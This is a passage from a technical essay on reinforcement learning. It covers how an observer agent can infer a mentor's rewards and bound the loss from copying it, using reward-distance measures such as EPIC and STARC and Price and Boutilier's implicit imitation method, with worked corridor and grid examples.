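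Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the data and treat it as the true one. They propose making the choice with the smallest worst-case loss across all the reward functions that fit. They call that loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task.

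Suppose that the observer wants to estimate r_A − r_B and knows that rewards lie between 0 and 1. After seeing only the left turn, its safest guess is 0.5, which could be wrong by as much as 0.5. After seeing the second agent as well, its safest guess is 0.05, which could be wrong by at most 0.05. If it only wanted to match the mentor's performance by the mentor's own standard, the left turn would have been enough, because an exact copy earns what the mentor earns under every reward function. (What the copy earns under the observer's reward function is another matter.)

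### A rational mentor and its mirror image

All these methods assume that the observer knows how the mentor turns its preferences into actions, whether perfectly, with a known amount of noise or with a known limit on its losses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

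Every planner p has an opposite, −p, which responds to any reward function R as p would respond to −R. Given −R, −p therefore produces the same policy as p given R, because the two sign changes cancel. So a perfectly rational agent that wants something behaves the same way as a perfectly anti-rational agent that wants to avoid it.

| Planner | Reward function | Why the mentor goes to A |
|---|---|---|
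| Rational: takes the policy with the highest value | 1 at A, 0.9 at B | A is the best site |
| Anti-rational: takes the policy with the lowest value | −1 at A, −0.9 at B | A is the worst site |
| Indifferent: follows one fixed policy regardless of reward | 0 everywhere | It would go there anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the mentor does, 0 for anything else | It enjoys each step |

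Moving the mentor to new buildings doesn't distinguish the first two rows, because the policy with the lowest value under −R is always the policy with the highest value under R. Noisy choices don't distinguish them either, because Boltzmann probabilities depend on Q/λ, which stays the same if Q and λ both change sign. Cao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity only because they assume λ is known and positive.

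An observer that wants to help could make a disastrous mistake if it took the mentor for the anti-rational agent, because it would try to keep the mentor away from A. Without any assumption about the planner, every reward function is compatible with the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the observer follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

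Preferring the simplest explanation gives the observer little reason to reject the anti-rational one, however far-fetched it seems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Turning R and p into −R and −p takes only a few extra symbols, so the anti-rational explanation is almost exactly as simple as the original.

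The indifferent and greedy explanations do even better on this measure. Any program for a planner and a reward function can also generate the policy, by running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines turn that policy into an indifferent planner or a greedy reward function, so these empty explanations are never much more complex than the simplest one that fits. This is true even though "maximise this reward" may seem much shorter than a list of everything an agent does in every situation.

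This argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to languages that can express the basic operations briefly, which seems fair. They also conjecture that a sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the empty ones, because human biases are so detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include many such quirks. The case against simplicity holds even without this conjecture, though, because the mirror image is enough to establish it.

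Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what agents tend to want and how sensibly they pursue it. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, and often agree on them. Assuming that the mentor is better at getting what it wants than at avoiding it rules out the mirror image. This is easy to accept for most mentors, but the observer has to start with that assumption.

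Evidence from inside the agent may help identify its reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if he has four tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. Her call fits both motives, but they involve different calculations, so someone who could inspect her reasoning might see whether she was working out the odds or reading Bob. They would still have to know what the parts of her reasoning represented.

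### Choices as evidence about the world

An onlooker could also learn something about the cards from Alice's call. The call suggests that she expects to win the hand if she wants money, but to lose it if she wants Bob to win. So even an observer that cares about the world and not the mentor's wishes may need to know what the mentor wants.

Watching many people may not solve this problem, even though individual tastes could average out. Economists had already studied how a crowd can stop being informative when everyone has the same preferences. Ohio State University's course notes, *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, describe the classic models from 1992, in which people choose one after another after seeing earlier choices. A herd can form in which everyone takes the same action, and behaviour may then carry no further information. In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational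 Learning* (2000), Smith and Sørensen allowed preferences to differ and found another possibility, which they named "confounded learning". Beliefs can settle at a point where past choices teach nobody anything decisive, while people of each type keep dividing between the two actions forever.

In a small example, a café lies behind one of two doors, left or right, and people arrive one at a time. Half of them are seekers, who take the door more likely to lead to the café. The other half are avoiders, who prefer the left door for other reasons and take it unless they are more than 80 per cent sure that the café is behind it. Nobody can tell from the outside which group a person belongs to.

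Each person also has a private hint, a number x between 0 and 1. High numbers are more common if the café is on the left (the probability density is 2x) and low numbers if it is on the right (the density is 2(1 − x)). A hint of x multiplies the odds that the café is on the left by x/(1 − x).

Suppose earlier choices have led everyone to believe that the café is on the left with probability 2/3, so the odds are 2 to 1. A seeker goes left if its hint keeps the odds above 1 to 1, which happens when x is above 1/3. An avoider goes left if its hint keeps the odds below 4 to 1, which happens when x is below 2/3.

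| | Share going left if the café is on the left | Share going left if the café is on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers | 8/9 | 4/9 |
| Avoiders | 4/9 | 8/9 |
| Whole crowd | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Two thirds of the crowd go left wherever the café is, so no newcomer learns anything about its location by watching them. Everyone is using a useful private hint, but the effects of these hints on the seekers' and avoiders' choices cancel exactly.

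The example doesn't depend on everyone starting with a belief of 2/3. When the belief is 1/2, a left turn is weak evidence that the café is on the left, because 69.5 per cent of people go left if it is there and 60.5 per cent if it isn't. When the belief is 0.8, those percentages swap, so a left turn is evidence that the café is on the right. The evidence weakens as the belief approaches 2/3 and disappears there, and a belief that gets close can settle at 2/3.

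A newcomer who knew each person's type would not have this difficulty. At a belief of 2/3, seeing a seeker go left would double the odds that the café is on the left, and seeing an avoider go left would halve them. Without that knowledge, the newcomer has to learn who wants what in some other way, such as by watching the same people make several choices and inferring their preferences and the state of the world together.

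## What a copied policy is worth under a different reward

An observer that has worked out what a mentor wants still has to decide whether to copy the mentor's policy. The loss from copying is the observer's best achievable value minus the value of the mentor's policy, both calculated under the observer's reward function. In the corridor, counting from the step of arrival at a site, the loss is 10 − 9 = 1.

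The observer can't calculate this loss exactly without knowing its own best policy, but it can bound the loss if it knows only how far apart the two reward functions are.

### A bound on the loss

Suppose the two reward functions differ by at most ε in every state, and the mentor's policy is optimal for the mentor. Let M(π) be the value of a policy π under the mentor's reward function and O(π) its value under the observer's.

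Take any single policy and reward it in both ways. The two rewards differ by at most ε on each step, so the two values differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + ... = ε/(1 − γ)

The Bellman equation gives the same bound, as in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019). If Δ is the largest gap between the two values in any state, the present step contributes at most ε to it and all later steps together contribute at most γΔ. Therefore Δ ≤ ε + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ ε/(1 − γ).

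Now let π_M be the mentor's best policy and π_O the observer's. Adding and subtracting the mentor's values splits the loss into three parts:

O(π_O) − O(π_M) = [O(π_O) − M(π_O)] + [M(π_O) − M(π_M)] + [M(π_M) − O(π_M)]

Each outer bracket compares one policy's value under the two reward functions, so it is at most ε/(1 − γ). The middle bracket can't be positive, because no policy is better for the mentor than π_M. So the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) proves this bound for a single agent that reuses the best policy from an old task on a new one, which is mathematically the same problem.

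In the corridor, ε is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, so the bound is 0.2/0.1 = 2, twice the actual loss. The outer brackets are both 1, their maximum, while the middle one is 9 − 10 = −1. The mentor's own preference for A has a strength of 1 and reduces the loss by that amount.

That protection disappears if the mentor is indifferent between the sites. Suppose the mentor receives 1 per step at either site and picks A, while the observer receives 0.9 per step at A and 1.1 at B. Their rewards still differ by at most 0.1 per step, but the observer earns a total of 9 by copying the mentor and could have earned 11 at B. The loss is 2, so no smaller bound would hold in every case.

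A mentor is safe to copy if its best policy beats every alternative by more than 2ε/(1 − γ) under the mentor's own reward, because that policy is then also best for the observer. With ε = 0.1, a gap of more than 0.2 per step between A and B guarantees that both agents prefer the same site. However, the observer can't tell how large the gap is from seeing an optimal mentor turn left.

The bound also extends to mentors that make mistakes. If the mentor's policy is worth at most t less than the best policy under the mentor's own reward, the middle bracket is at most t, so the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) + t. The term 2ε/(1 − γ) grows as γ approaches 1, but so does the largest value a policy can have. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and the term is always 2ε times that limit.

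*Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to reward functions that are not known in advance. Its algorithm computes good policies for a finite set of reward functions, chosen so that every other reward function in the family is close to one in the set. Given a new reward function, it returns the policy computed for a nearby one. An observer can't choose its mentors this way, so it may not find one whose reward function is close to its own.

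### Large differences that cost nothing

The loss from copying is guaranteed to be small when the two rewards are similar, but it can also be small when they aren't. If the observer receives 100 per step at A and −50 at B, its reward at A differs from the mentor's by 99, and the bound rises to 1,980. Yet the observer loses nothing by copying, because both agents do best by going to A. An observer that receives 5 more than the mentor in every state, including the corridor, also loses nothing, although its bound is 100.

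The worst mentor to copy is one whose rewards are the exact opposite of the observer's. If the observer receives −1 at A and −0.9 at B, every policy's value to the observer is the negative of its value to the mentor, so the mentor's best policy is the observer's worst. Going to A is worth −10 to the observer and staying in the corridor is worth 0, even though the mentor's and observer's rewards never differ by more than 2.

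Filos and colleagues found this pattern in a grid world of coloured coins. An imitation learner scored 1.0 when it had to collect both red and green coins. Before any retraining, it scored 0 when it had to avoid one colour and −1.0 when it had to avoid both. One episode of practice at the new task made no difference, but 100 episodes brought a full recovery. In a driving simulator, they also tested mentors whose behaviour was irrelevant to the learner's task. These were cars that stood still, while the learner's car had to speed up and reach a particular lane. Imitation did very badly there too, and ordinary reinforcement learning did best.

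The numerical distance between two reward functions is therefore a poor measure of how much two agents' goals overlap. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains why. Multiplying a reward function by a large positive number can move it arbitrarily far from the original without changing how it ranks policies. Multiplying two opposed functions by a tiny positive number can make them nearly equal numerically, though they stay opposed. If the opposed rewards in the corridor were a hundred times smaller, they would differ by at most 0.02 and copying would lose only 0.1, but that would still be the most the observer could lose.

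### Measures that ignore irrelevant differences

A better measure would discard the differences that don't affect behaviour before comparing what is left. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed the first such measure that doesn't require training a policy, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC. It ignores scale, constants and potential shaping. To remove the shaping, it replaces each reward R(s, a, s′) with

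R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, U, Y) − R(s, U, Y) − γR(X, U, Y)]

where X and Y are states drawn at random, U is a random action and E denotes the average. If shaping raises the potential of s by 1, then R(s, a, s′) falls by 1. The average of R(s, U, Y) falls by 1 as well, and since the formula subtracts it, the two changes cancel. The other terms remove the potential of s′ and any constant.

EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen range of transitions, so their scale doesn't affect the result. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). It is 0 for equivalent reward functions, 1 for opposed ones and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

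When rewards depend only on the current state, as they do in the corridor, the adjusted reward is γ times the amount by which the next state's reward exceeds the average. In the table, the corridor and junction count as one state with a reward of 0, and that state, A, and B have equal weight. The mentor's reward is 1 at A and 0.9 at B throughout the table.

| Observer's rewards at A and B | Largest difference from the mentor's | Loss from copying | EPIC distance |
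|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 10 and 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 and −50 | 99 | 0 | 0.60 |
| −1 and −0.9 | 2 | 10 | 1 |

EPIC handles the rescaled and opposed rewards correctly, but it puts the observer with 100 and −50 far from the mentor even though copying loses it no reward. It does so with good reason, because Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC to work without a transition model, so that it would also apply if the environment changed. In their example, a user prefers A to B and B to C, while a learned reward function ranks A above C and C above B. An agent trained on the learned reward goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite. The observer with 100 and −50 has a similar problem. If a shelf blocked the way to A, the mentor would go to B, and an observer that followed it there would get −500 instead of 0.

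Gleave and colleagues prove that the loss from copying an optimal mentor is at most a constant times the EPIC distance, so the loss goes to zero as the distance does. But the constant can be very large, because it depends on how well the chosen transitions cover the ones that the best policies use. With two actions in each of the table's three states, the theorem's upper limit on the loss in the first row is over 200, though the best policy is worth only 10. The theorem gives no lower limit, and Gleave and colleagues point out that no measure could give one for every environment. For example, if the next state were random regardless of the agent's action, all policies would be equally good and copying would lose nothing.

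STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of measures that gives both upper and lower limits by comparing reward functions within a single environment. One version first replaces the reward for each action with the action's advantage, which is how much better it is to take that action and then follow some fixed policy than to follow the fixed policy from the start. This removes potential shaping and any shifting of reward among an action's possible next states. It then divides each resulting function by its size and measures the distance between the two. The distance is zero exactly when the two reward functions rank all policies in the same order.

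Skalse and colleagues express losses as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies' values, so the loss of 0.1 in the shrunken corridor is as serious as the loss of 10 in the original. If the STARC distance between two reward functions is small, switching from any policy to one that scores at least as high under the second loses only a small share under the first. If the distance is large, some such switch loses a large share. Any other measure with both guarantees agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

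However, the lower limit applies to the worst pair of policies, which may not include the mentor's best policy. For the observer with 100 and −50, the damaging change is from staying in the corridor to going to B, a change the mentor would welcome. A large STARC distance is therefore a reason for the observer not to trust the mentor's whole ranking of policies, but it doesn't show that the observer would lose much reward by copying the mentor's best policy.

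*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) includes a weaker measure, "best-response distance", that comes closer to the loss from copying. It measures how well the best action under an estimated reward function does under the true one. This is the relevant measure for an observer that will copy one policy in a fixed environment, and it is zero for 100 and −50. EPIC or STARC is more useful to an observer that expects the environment to change or the mentor to switch policies.

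Skalse and colleagues tested how well the measures track losses in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, using 49,152 pairs of reward functions. The distance between two reward functions correlated with the loss from following the other function's best policy at 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. A measure from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), which adapts EPIC to a known transition model, reached 0.782. STARC's estimates were rougher in a simulated robot arm with continuous movement, where the estimated distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it was about 0.9 instead of the true value of 0. The other reward functions were still in the expected order, with the opposed one furthest away at about 1.7.

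Another difficulty is that an observer has usually seen rewards for only some transitions. A grid of 100 squares has at least 10,000 conceivable moves from one square to another, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring square can make fewer than 400 of them. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, show that missing transitions badly affect EPIC. They gave every move in an eight-state world a reward of 1, added random shaping and checked whether EPIC's adjustment removed it. With every transition present, the adjusted reward was the same each time. With about a third missing, its standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77 per cent missing, 7.36. Their own measure, SRRD, bases its averages on the transitions that are present and was more stable. They also object that STARC requires estimating the value of a policy, which can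 take nearly as much computation as the training that these measures were meant to avoid.

Even with good data, the distance between two reward functions may be a poor predictor of what a learner achieves in practice. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) points out that a reward function can match its designer's intent and still be hard to learn from. A robot rewarded only for completing a task may get too little feedback to learn efficiently. Shaping can speed up learning, but EPIC removes shaping by design, so two reward functions with an EPIC distance of zero may differ greatly in how easy they are to learn from.

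### Matching the mentor's features

A learner can match a mentor's performance without identifying the mentor's reward function. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed how in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). They assumed that the mentor's reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, with unknown weights. A policy's value is then the sum, with the same weights, of the expected discounted total of each feature. If the learner's totals equal the mentor's, the two policies have the same value whatever the weights are.

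Their algorithm looks for the weights under which the mentor most outperforms every policy in its collection, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds that policy to the collection. It repeats this until no weights of limited size put the mentor ahead by more than a small margin. The learner can then choose or mix policies from the collection to come close to the mentor's totals. The last weights the algorithm tried need not resemble the mentor's.

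In the corridor, let the features be presence at A and presence at B. The mentor's totals are 10 and 0, so a learner that matches them earns 10 under the mentor's weights of 1 and 0.9, but 9 under the observer's weights of 0.9 and 1. Feature matching therefore guarantees the observer exactly the reward that the mentor's policy earns under the observer's weights, which may be the least it could get. If the observer's reward also depends on something other than these features, such as avoiding a wet floor, the guarantee fails, because a learner could match both totals by a wetter route.

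In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Umar Syed and Robert Schapire treated the problem as a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks the weights under which that policy does worst compared with the mentor. If the learner knows which features are good, it can sometimes beat the mentor. Suppose the mentor wastes a step before going to A, so its totals are 9 and 0. A learner that goes straight there collects 10 and 0, which is better under any positive weight on A. But an observer with the opposed rewards would do worse with the improved policy, getting −10 from it and −9 from the mentor's.

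Lazzati and Metelli's distinction between imitation loss and planning loss explains why both methods can meet their own objectives and still fail such an observer. An imitation loss compares the learner's value with the mentor's under the same reward function, while a planning loss compares it with the best achievable value. Perfect matching removes the imitation loss, but the observer's loss from copying is a planning loss under its own reward function, which matching does not reduce.

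### Learning from what not to do

If a mentor's best policy is the observer's worst, the observer can learn what to avoid, but this doesn't identify the best policy because there are usually many ways to differ from the worst one. An observer with rewards of −1 at A and −0.9 at B could avoid the mentor's choice of A by going to B, but this would be worth −9, hardly better than the −10 from copying.

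Negative examples are more useful alongside positive ones. Suppose successful runs end at B with the lights off, and failed runs end at A with the lights off. From the successes alone, a learner can't tell whether the site or the darkness matters. The failed runs also end in darkness, which suggests that the site matters.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016), by Kyriacos Shiarlis, João Messias and Shimon Whiteson, presents a method based on this idea. The method searches for a reward function whose policy matches the feature totals of the successful demonstrations and differs from those of the failed ones. In experiments with simulated and real robot data, it learned faster and generalised better than a standard method that used only the successes, especially when there were few successful demonstrations. Failed demonstrations are often easy to get, since people produce them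 whenever they learn by trial and error.

The method needs someone to label each demonstration as a success or a failure. An observer with its own reward function can do this itself if it can tell how much reward it would have received in the states the mentor visited. It should label by its own reward, not by whether the mentor succeeded, because when their objectives are opposed, the mentor's greatest success is a failure for the observer, and one of the mentor's failed attempts may be worth copying.

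## Learning the environment from a mentor instead of its policy

An observer that scores the mentor's states by its own reward function can sort good runs from bad ones, and it can also learn from every run how the environment works. From the mentor's walk, it learns that the corridor leads to the junction and that some action at the junction leads to A. Both facts hold whatever the mentor's goals are, so the observer can use them without deciding whether the mentor likes A, is indifferent to it or, like Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational agent, dislikes it and plans badly.

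Price and Boutilier turned this idea into a learning method called implicit imitation. The observer records the mentor's moves from state to state and values the states by its own rewards. When it works out its own best course, it includes "do whatever the mentor did here" as one more option, which it can reject at any state.

### One more option in the Bellman equation

The Bellman equation for an agent's best achievable value includes a maximum over actions:

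V(s) = Rₒ(s) + γ maxₐ Σₜ Prₒ(s, a, t) V(t)

Here Prₒ(s, a, t) is the probability that action a takes the observer from state s to state t. The observer doesn't know these probabilities at first, so it estimates them by counting how often each action it tries leads to each state. Until it has tried an action, it relies on a prior guess, such as that every neighbouring state is equally likely.

The observer can count the mentor's moves too. If the mentor goes from the junction to A on 50 visits out of 50, the observer estimates the probability Prₘ(junction, A) as close to 1. Price and Boutilier call this step model extraction. Because the observer can't see the mentor's actions, it learns that some action leads from the junction to A but not which of its own actions does so. The augmented Bellman equation uses the information anyway:

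V(s) = Rₒ(s) + γ max{ maxₐ Σₜ Prₒ(s, a, t) V(t), Σₜ Prₘ(s, t) V(t) }

The new term, Σₜ Prₘ(s, t) V(t), is the expected value of making the mentor's move from s and then acting as well as possible under the observer's own reward function.

The augmented equation is valid because, for an observer that knew all the probabilities, it would have the same solution as the ordinary one. Price and Boutilier assume that, wherever the mentor acts, the observer has some action with the same probabilities of reaching each next state. The new term therefore equals one of the values already in the inner maximum, or an average of them if the mentor chooses at random among several actions. In both cases it can't exceed the largest of those values.

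The extra term helps while the observer knows little. The observer spreads its attempts over many states and actions, whereas an expert mentor repeats a few actions. The observer may therefore soon have more data on the mentor's unknown action at a state than on any of its own actions there.

Vₘ, the value to the observer of always copying the mentor, is a lower bound on V. V can be higher because the observer can copy only some of the mentor's moves.

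| Position | Following the mentor throughout (Vₘ) | The observer's best value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 |
| Junction | 8.1 | 9 |
| One step before the junction | 7.29 | 8.1 |
| Two steps before the junction | 6.56 | 7.29 |

An observer can fill in the Vₘ column just by watching, before it acts. Suppose it later finds that turning right at the junction leads to B. Turning right is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than the 8.1 for the mentor's left turn, so the observer rejects the left turn. But it still knows from the mentor that the corridor leads to the junction. One step earlier, the mentor's move is now worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the values of earlier moves increase in the same way, back to the start of the corridor.

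The method also works when the mentor's goals are opposed to the observer's. If the observer receives −1 at A and −0.9 at B, the mentor's move from the junction is worth −9 to the observer. Staying in the corridor is worth 0, so taking the maximum rules out the mentor's move. The lower bound of −9 is correct but doesn't affect the result.

In their 1999 paper, Price and Boutilier suggested that an observer could also learn from a mentor that reaches states the observer considers bad, though they had not tried this. The augmented equation makes little use of such observations. It passes over a low-valued move in favor of a higher-valued one, and the observer doesn't learn which of its own actions to avoid.

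### Trusting the estimates and choosing an action

The equation can mislead an observer that has rarely or never seen the mentor at a given state. Prₘ is then little more than a prior guess, and the observer can't send the mentor to that state to check it. If the guess gives some chance of reaching a rewarding state, the observer may believe in a move that doesn't exist.

Price and Boutilier therefore subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each estimate before comparing the estimates. For every action, and for the mentor's move, the observer counts how often each possible next state occurs, starting from small counts that represent its prior guess. A next state with count α out of a total of n has estimated probability α/n, with variance α(n − α)/(n²(n + 1)). The observer finds σ², the variance of a move's value, by multiplying each next state's variance by V(t)², adding the results and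 multiplying the sum by γ². The penalty is cσ, where c sets how cautious the observer is. With c = 5, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that at least 96 per cent of any distribution lies within 5σ of its mean.

Suppose the junction's neighbouring states are A (worth 9), B (worth 10) and the last step of the corridor (worth 7.29). The observer starts with a count of 1 for each.

| Move from the junction | Estimated value | σ | Value minus 5σ |
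|---|---|---|---|
| An action the observer has never tried | 7.89 | 3.25 | −8.3 |
| The mentor's move, seen 50 times | 8.09 | 0.29 | 6.6 |
| The observer's right turn, tried 10 times | 8.74 | 1.14 | 3.0 |
| The observer's right turn, tried 50 times | 8.94 | 0.30 | 7.4 |

The observer uses whichever estimate is higher after the penalty. In this example, it prefers the mentor's move until it has turned right about 30 times, even though each turn took it to the better site. The test is meant to stop the observer from overrating a mentor it has hardly seen, but it can also make the observer slow to choose a better move than the mentor's when it has seen the mentor often.

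Once the mentor's move wins the comparison, the observer has to guess which of its own actions reproduces it. It picks the action whose estimated results are closest to the mentor's. Price and Boutilier describe the measure of closeness as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way of comparing two probability distributions, but the formula they print is

−Σₜ Prₒ(s, a, t) log Prₘ(s, t)

which leaves out part of that measure. The omission can matter. If the mentor's move leads to one state 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent of the time, an exact copy scores 0.67 on the printed formula, while an action that always leads to the first state scores 0.51 and so counts as closer. The full divergence would be 0 for the exact copy. In worlds where every action is equally noisy, the missing part is the same for all of them and the choice doesn't change.

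The observer also uses the mentor to decide which states' values to recalculate, since recalculating all of them after every observation would be slow. Whenever it sees the mentor leave a state s, it updates V(s) and then a fixed number of other states, starting with those whose values are likely to change most, as in an existing algorithm called prioritized sweeping. Price and Boutilier call these extra updates focusing. In their experiments all values start at zero, so any state from which the mentor's path leads to something the observer wants soon has a higher value than the states around it, and the observer heads there.

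The observer takes a random action on a small share of steps, so it keeps testing actions that look poor. If it tries every action in every state infinitely often, it converges to the same best policy it would have found alone, though implicit imitation changes how quickly it does so.

### Mazes, a shortcut and two mentors

Price and Boutilier tested the method on simulated grids. The mentor in each experiment was an expert that made a random move about one per cent of the time. A control agent used the same learning algorithm without a mentor. They averaged the results over ten runs.

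In the simplest test, the observer, control and mentor all had to cross an empty 10 × 10 grid to a goal in the opposite corner, and 10 per cent of moves went astray. The observer improved faster than the control, though both eventually reached the same standard. The advantage grew on a 13 × 13 grid, because the area that a lone learner must search grows faster than the length of the best path. When 40 per cent of moves went astray, the advantage shrank but did not disappear.

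The largest gain came in a 25 × 25 maze with 286 obstacles, where the best route was 133 steps long and side passages ran up to 22 steps. The observer had a reliable set of values after about 20,000 steps and quickly reached the best possible rate of about six goals per 1,000 steps. The control had not yet reached the goal by then. It took about 200,000 steps to learn, and even then reached only four goals per 1,000 steps because it was still exploring heavily. The 1999 paper gives about 150,000 steps for the control, so the mentor reduced learning time by a factor of seven to ten. The mentor had the same goal as the observer, so this result shows how much the mentor's information helps under good conditions.

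In another maze, the observer and the mentor had different goals. The observer could reach its goal by a long route or by a shortcut lined with cells that sent an agent back to the start. A learner making random moves hardly ever got through the shortcut, so both the observer and the control found the long route first. The mentor took the shortcut on the way to its own goal. Once the observer had reached its goal by the long route, it could assign a high value to the far end of the shortcut, and its goal rate rose to almost double the control's. An exact copy of the mentor would have taken the shortcut and then continued to the mentor's goal.

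The observer benefited only because the mentor travelled in a useful direction. Price and Boutilier note that watching a mentor take the shortcut the other way would not have helped an observer that didn't already know moves were reversible. The two agents' goals were also different but not opposed, so the experiment doesn't show how much an observer gains from a mentor it would rather avoid. Price's doctoral thesis, *Accelerating reinforcement learning through imitation* (2002), likewise reports experiments in which the method handled transfer between agents with different reward structures and selected the relevant parts of an example.

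With several mentors, the augmented equation takes the maximum over the observer's own moves and those of every mentor, so the observer can follow one mentor in one state and another in the next. In one test, the observer had to get from location 1 to location 4, while one mentor travelled from 3 to 5 and the other from 2 to 4. The observer combined parts of both routes with its own exploration and learned much faster than the control.

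The mentors' small random errors were probably useful. Price and Boutilier found that mentors in moderately noisy environments, or with somewhat random policies, gave broader guidance because they visited more states. An observer can also learn from a mentor's detours without having to work out whether they were mistakes.

Price and Boutilier built one grid to make imitation fail. It contained four islands surrounded by obstacles, each worth 5, while the real goal was worth 1. The islands could be entered only diagonally, and none of the agents could move diagonally. The mentor walked around the outside, so the observer never saw what the mentor's moves did next to the islands, and it initially assumed those moves had some chance of leading in. Without the uncertainty penalty, the observer consistently got stuck there. With a penalty of 5σ, it always escaped and did only slightly worse than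 the control.

### When the observer can't make the mentor's moves

The uncertainty penalty doesn't help when the mentor can do something that the observer can't. In the earlier example, a robot on wheels watches the mentor climb a flight of steps to A. After enough observations, the robot correctly predicts, with little uncertainty, that the mentor's move from the foot of the steps leads to A, so the augmented equation values the foot of the steps at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. None of the robot's own actions gets it up the steps, but the value stays high because it comes from the mentor's move, so the robot keeps going back.

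To deal with this, Price and Boutilier's *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Agents with Heterogeneous Actions* adds a feasibility test. At each state, the observer compares each of its own actions with the mentor's by checking, for every possible next state, whether the two estimated probabilities differ by more than chance could easily explain. With r possible next states, it makes r comparisons, so it uses a stricter significance level of α/r for each to keep the overall risk of a false alarm near α. If all of its actions differ from the mentor's, it drops the mentor's term at that state.

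Until it has enough data to test this, the observer assumes that it can do what the mentor does. It tends to correct a wrong assumption, because overestimating a state's value leads it to return there, try its actions and collect the missing data.

Dropping the term can also lose useful guidance. If the foot of the steps looks worthless, so does the path to it, and the robot may never discover a nearby ramp. Before giving up on the mentor's move, the observer therefore looks for a detour of at most k steps that rejoins the mentor's path further on. If its own model already contains one, it can safely drop the mentor's term, because value now propagates back along the detour. If not, it keeps the term while it searches the area with random walks, and stops searching after n failed attempts.

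In one experiment, the mentor could move north, south, east and west, while the learners could move only north, south, north-east and south-west. To copy one step east, a learner had to go north-east and then south. The observer with the feasibility test learned fastest. The observer without it had some early successes, but it kept trying moves it couldn't make, and in the long run it did worse than the control that had no mentor. The same pattern appeared when all the agents had the same moves but obstacles blocked the learners on the mentor's route. Even when obstacles covered all but two of the states on that route, the observer with the feasibility test built a parallel path and kept a small advantage over the control.

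The search for detours mattered most in a grid with a river three steps wide, where each step in the water carried a penalty of 0.2 and the goal on the far side gave a reward of 1. The mentor crossed by moving east, which the learners couldn't do. Both observers followed its guidance into the river and lost reward. The observer with only the feasibility test concluded that it couldn't copy the crossing and avoided the river from then on. The one that also searched for detours kept losing reward until it found a way across, and then quickly learned the best route. The control reached the goal in only one of its ten runs. Copying part of a mentor's route can evidently be worse for a time than staying on the near side, and searching for a detour helps only if one exists.

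Price and Boutilier give the practical example of a new controller for a group of lifts. The old controller has already adapted to the people in the building, but the new one may have different sensors and controls, which would prevent it from copying the old one's commands. It could still learn from what happened when the old controller ran the lifts.

Many later researchers have studied learning from states without actions, though usually with the aim of matching the mentor. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys this work and gives the example of a slow robot that watches a fast one and can't reproduce its moves. Some methods for such cases train the learner to visit each state about as often as the mentor does. That solves the problem of different bodies, but an observer with different goals would still end up where the mentor does. The survey leaves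 out methods in which the learner also uses rewards from the environment, though these methods are closer to implicit imitation.

### Explored, augmented and blind regions

How much a mentor helps depends on where its path lies relative to what the observer already knows and wants. Price and Boutilier divide the states that matter to the observer into three regions. In the explored region, the observer has tried its actions often enough to know what they do. In the augmented region, it lacks that experience but has seen the mentor there, so it has better value estimates but doesn't yet know which actions to take. In the blind region, it has only its prior guesses.

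An observer starts at the mouth of the corridor after watching the mentor. For this observer, the corridor, the junction and A are augmented, and the way to B is blind. As the observer walks, it learns which actions move it forward, and the corridor becomes explored. A wrong action there leaves it in the corridor or sends it back a step, so it can try again. If a wrong step dropped it through a trapdoor into an unknown cellar, it would lose the mentor's guidance until it found its way back.

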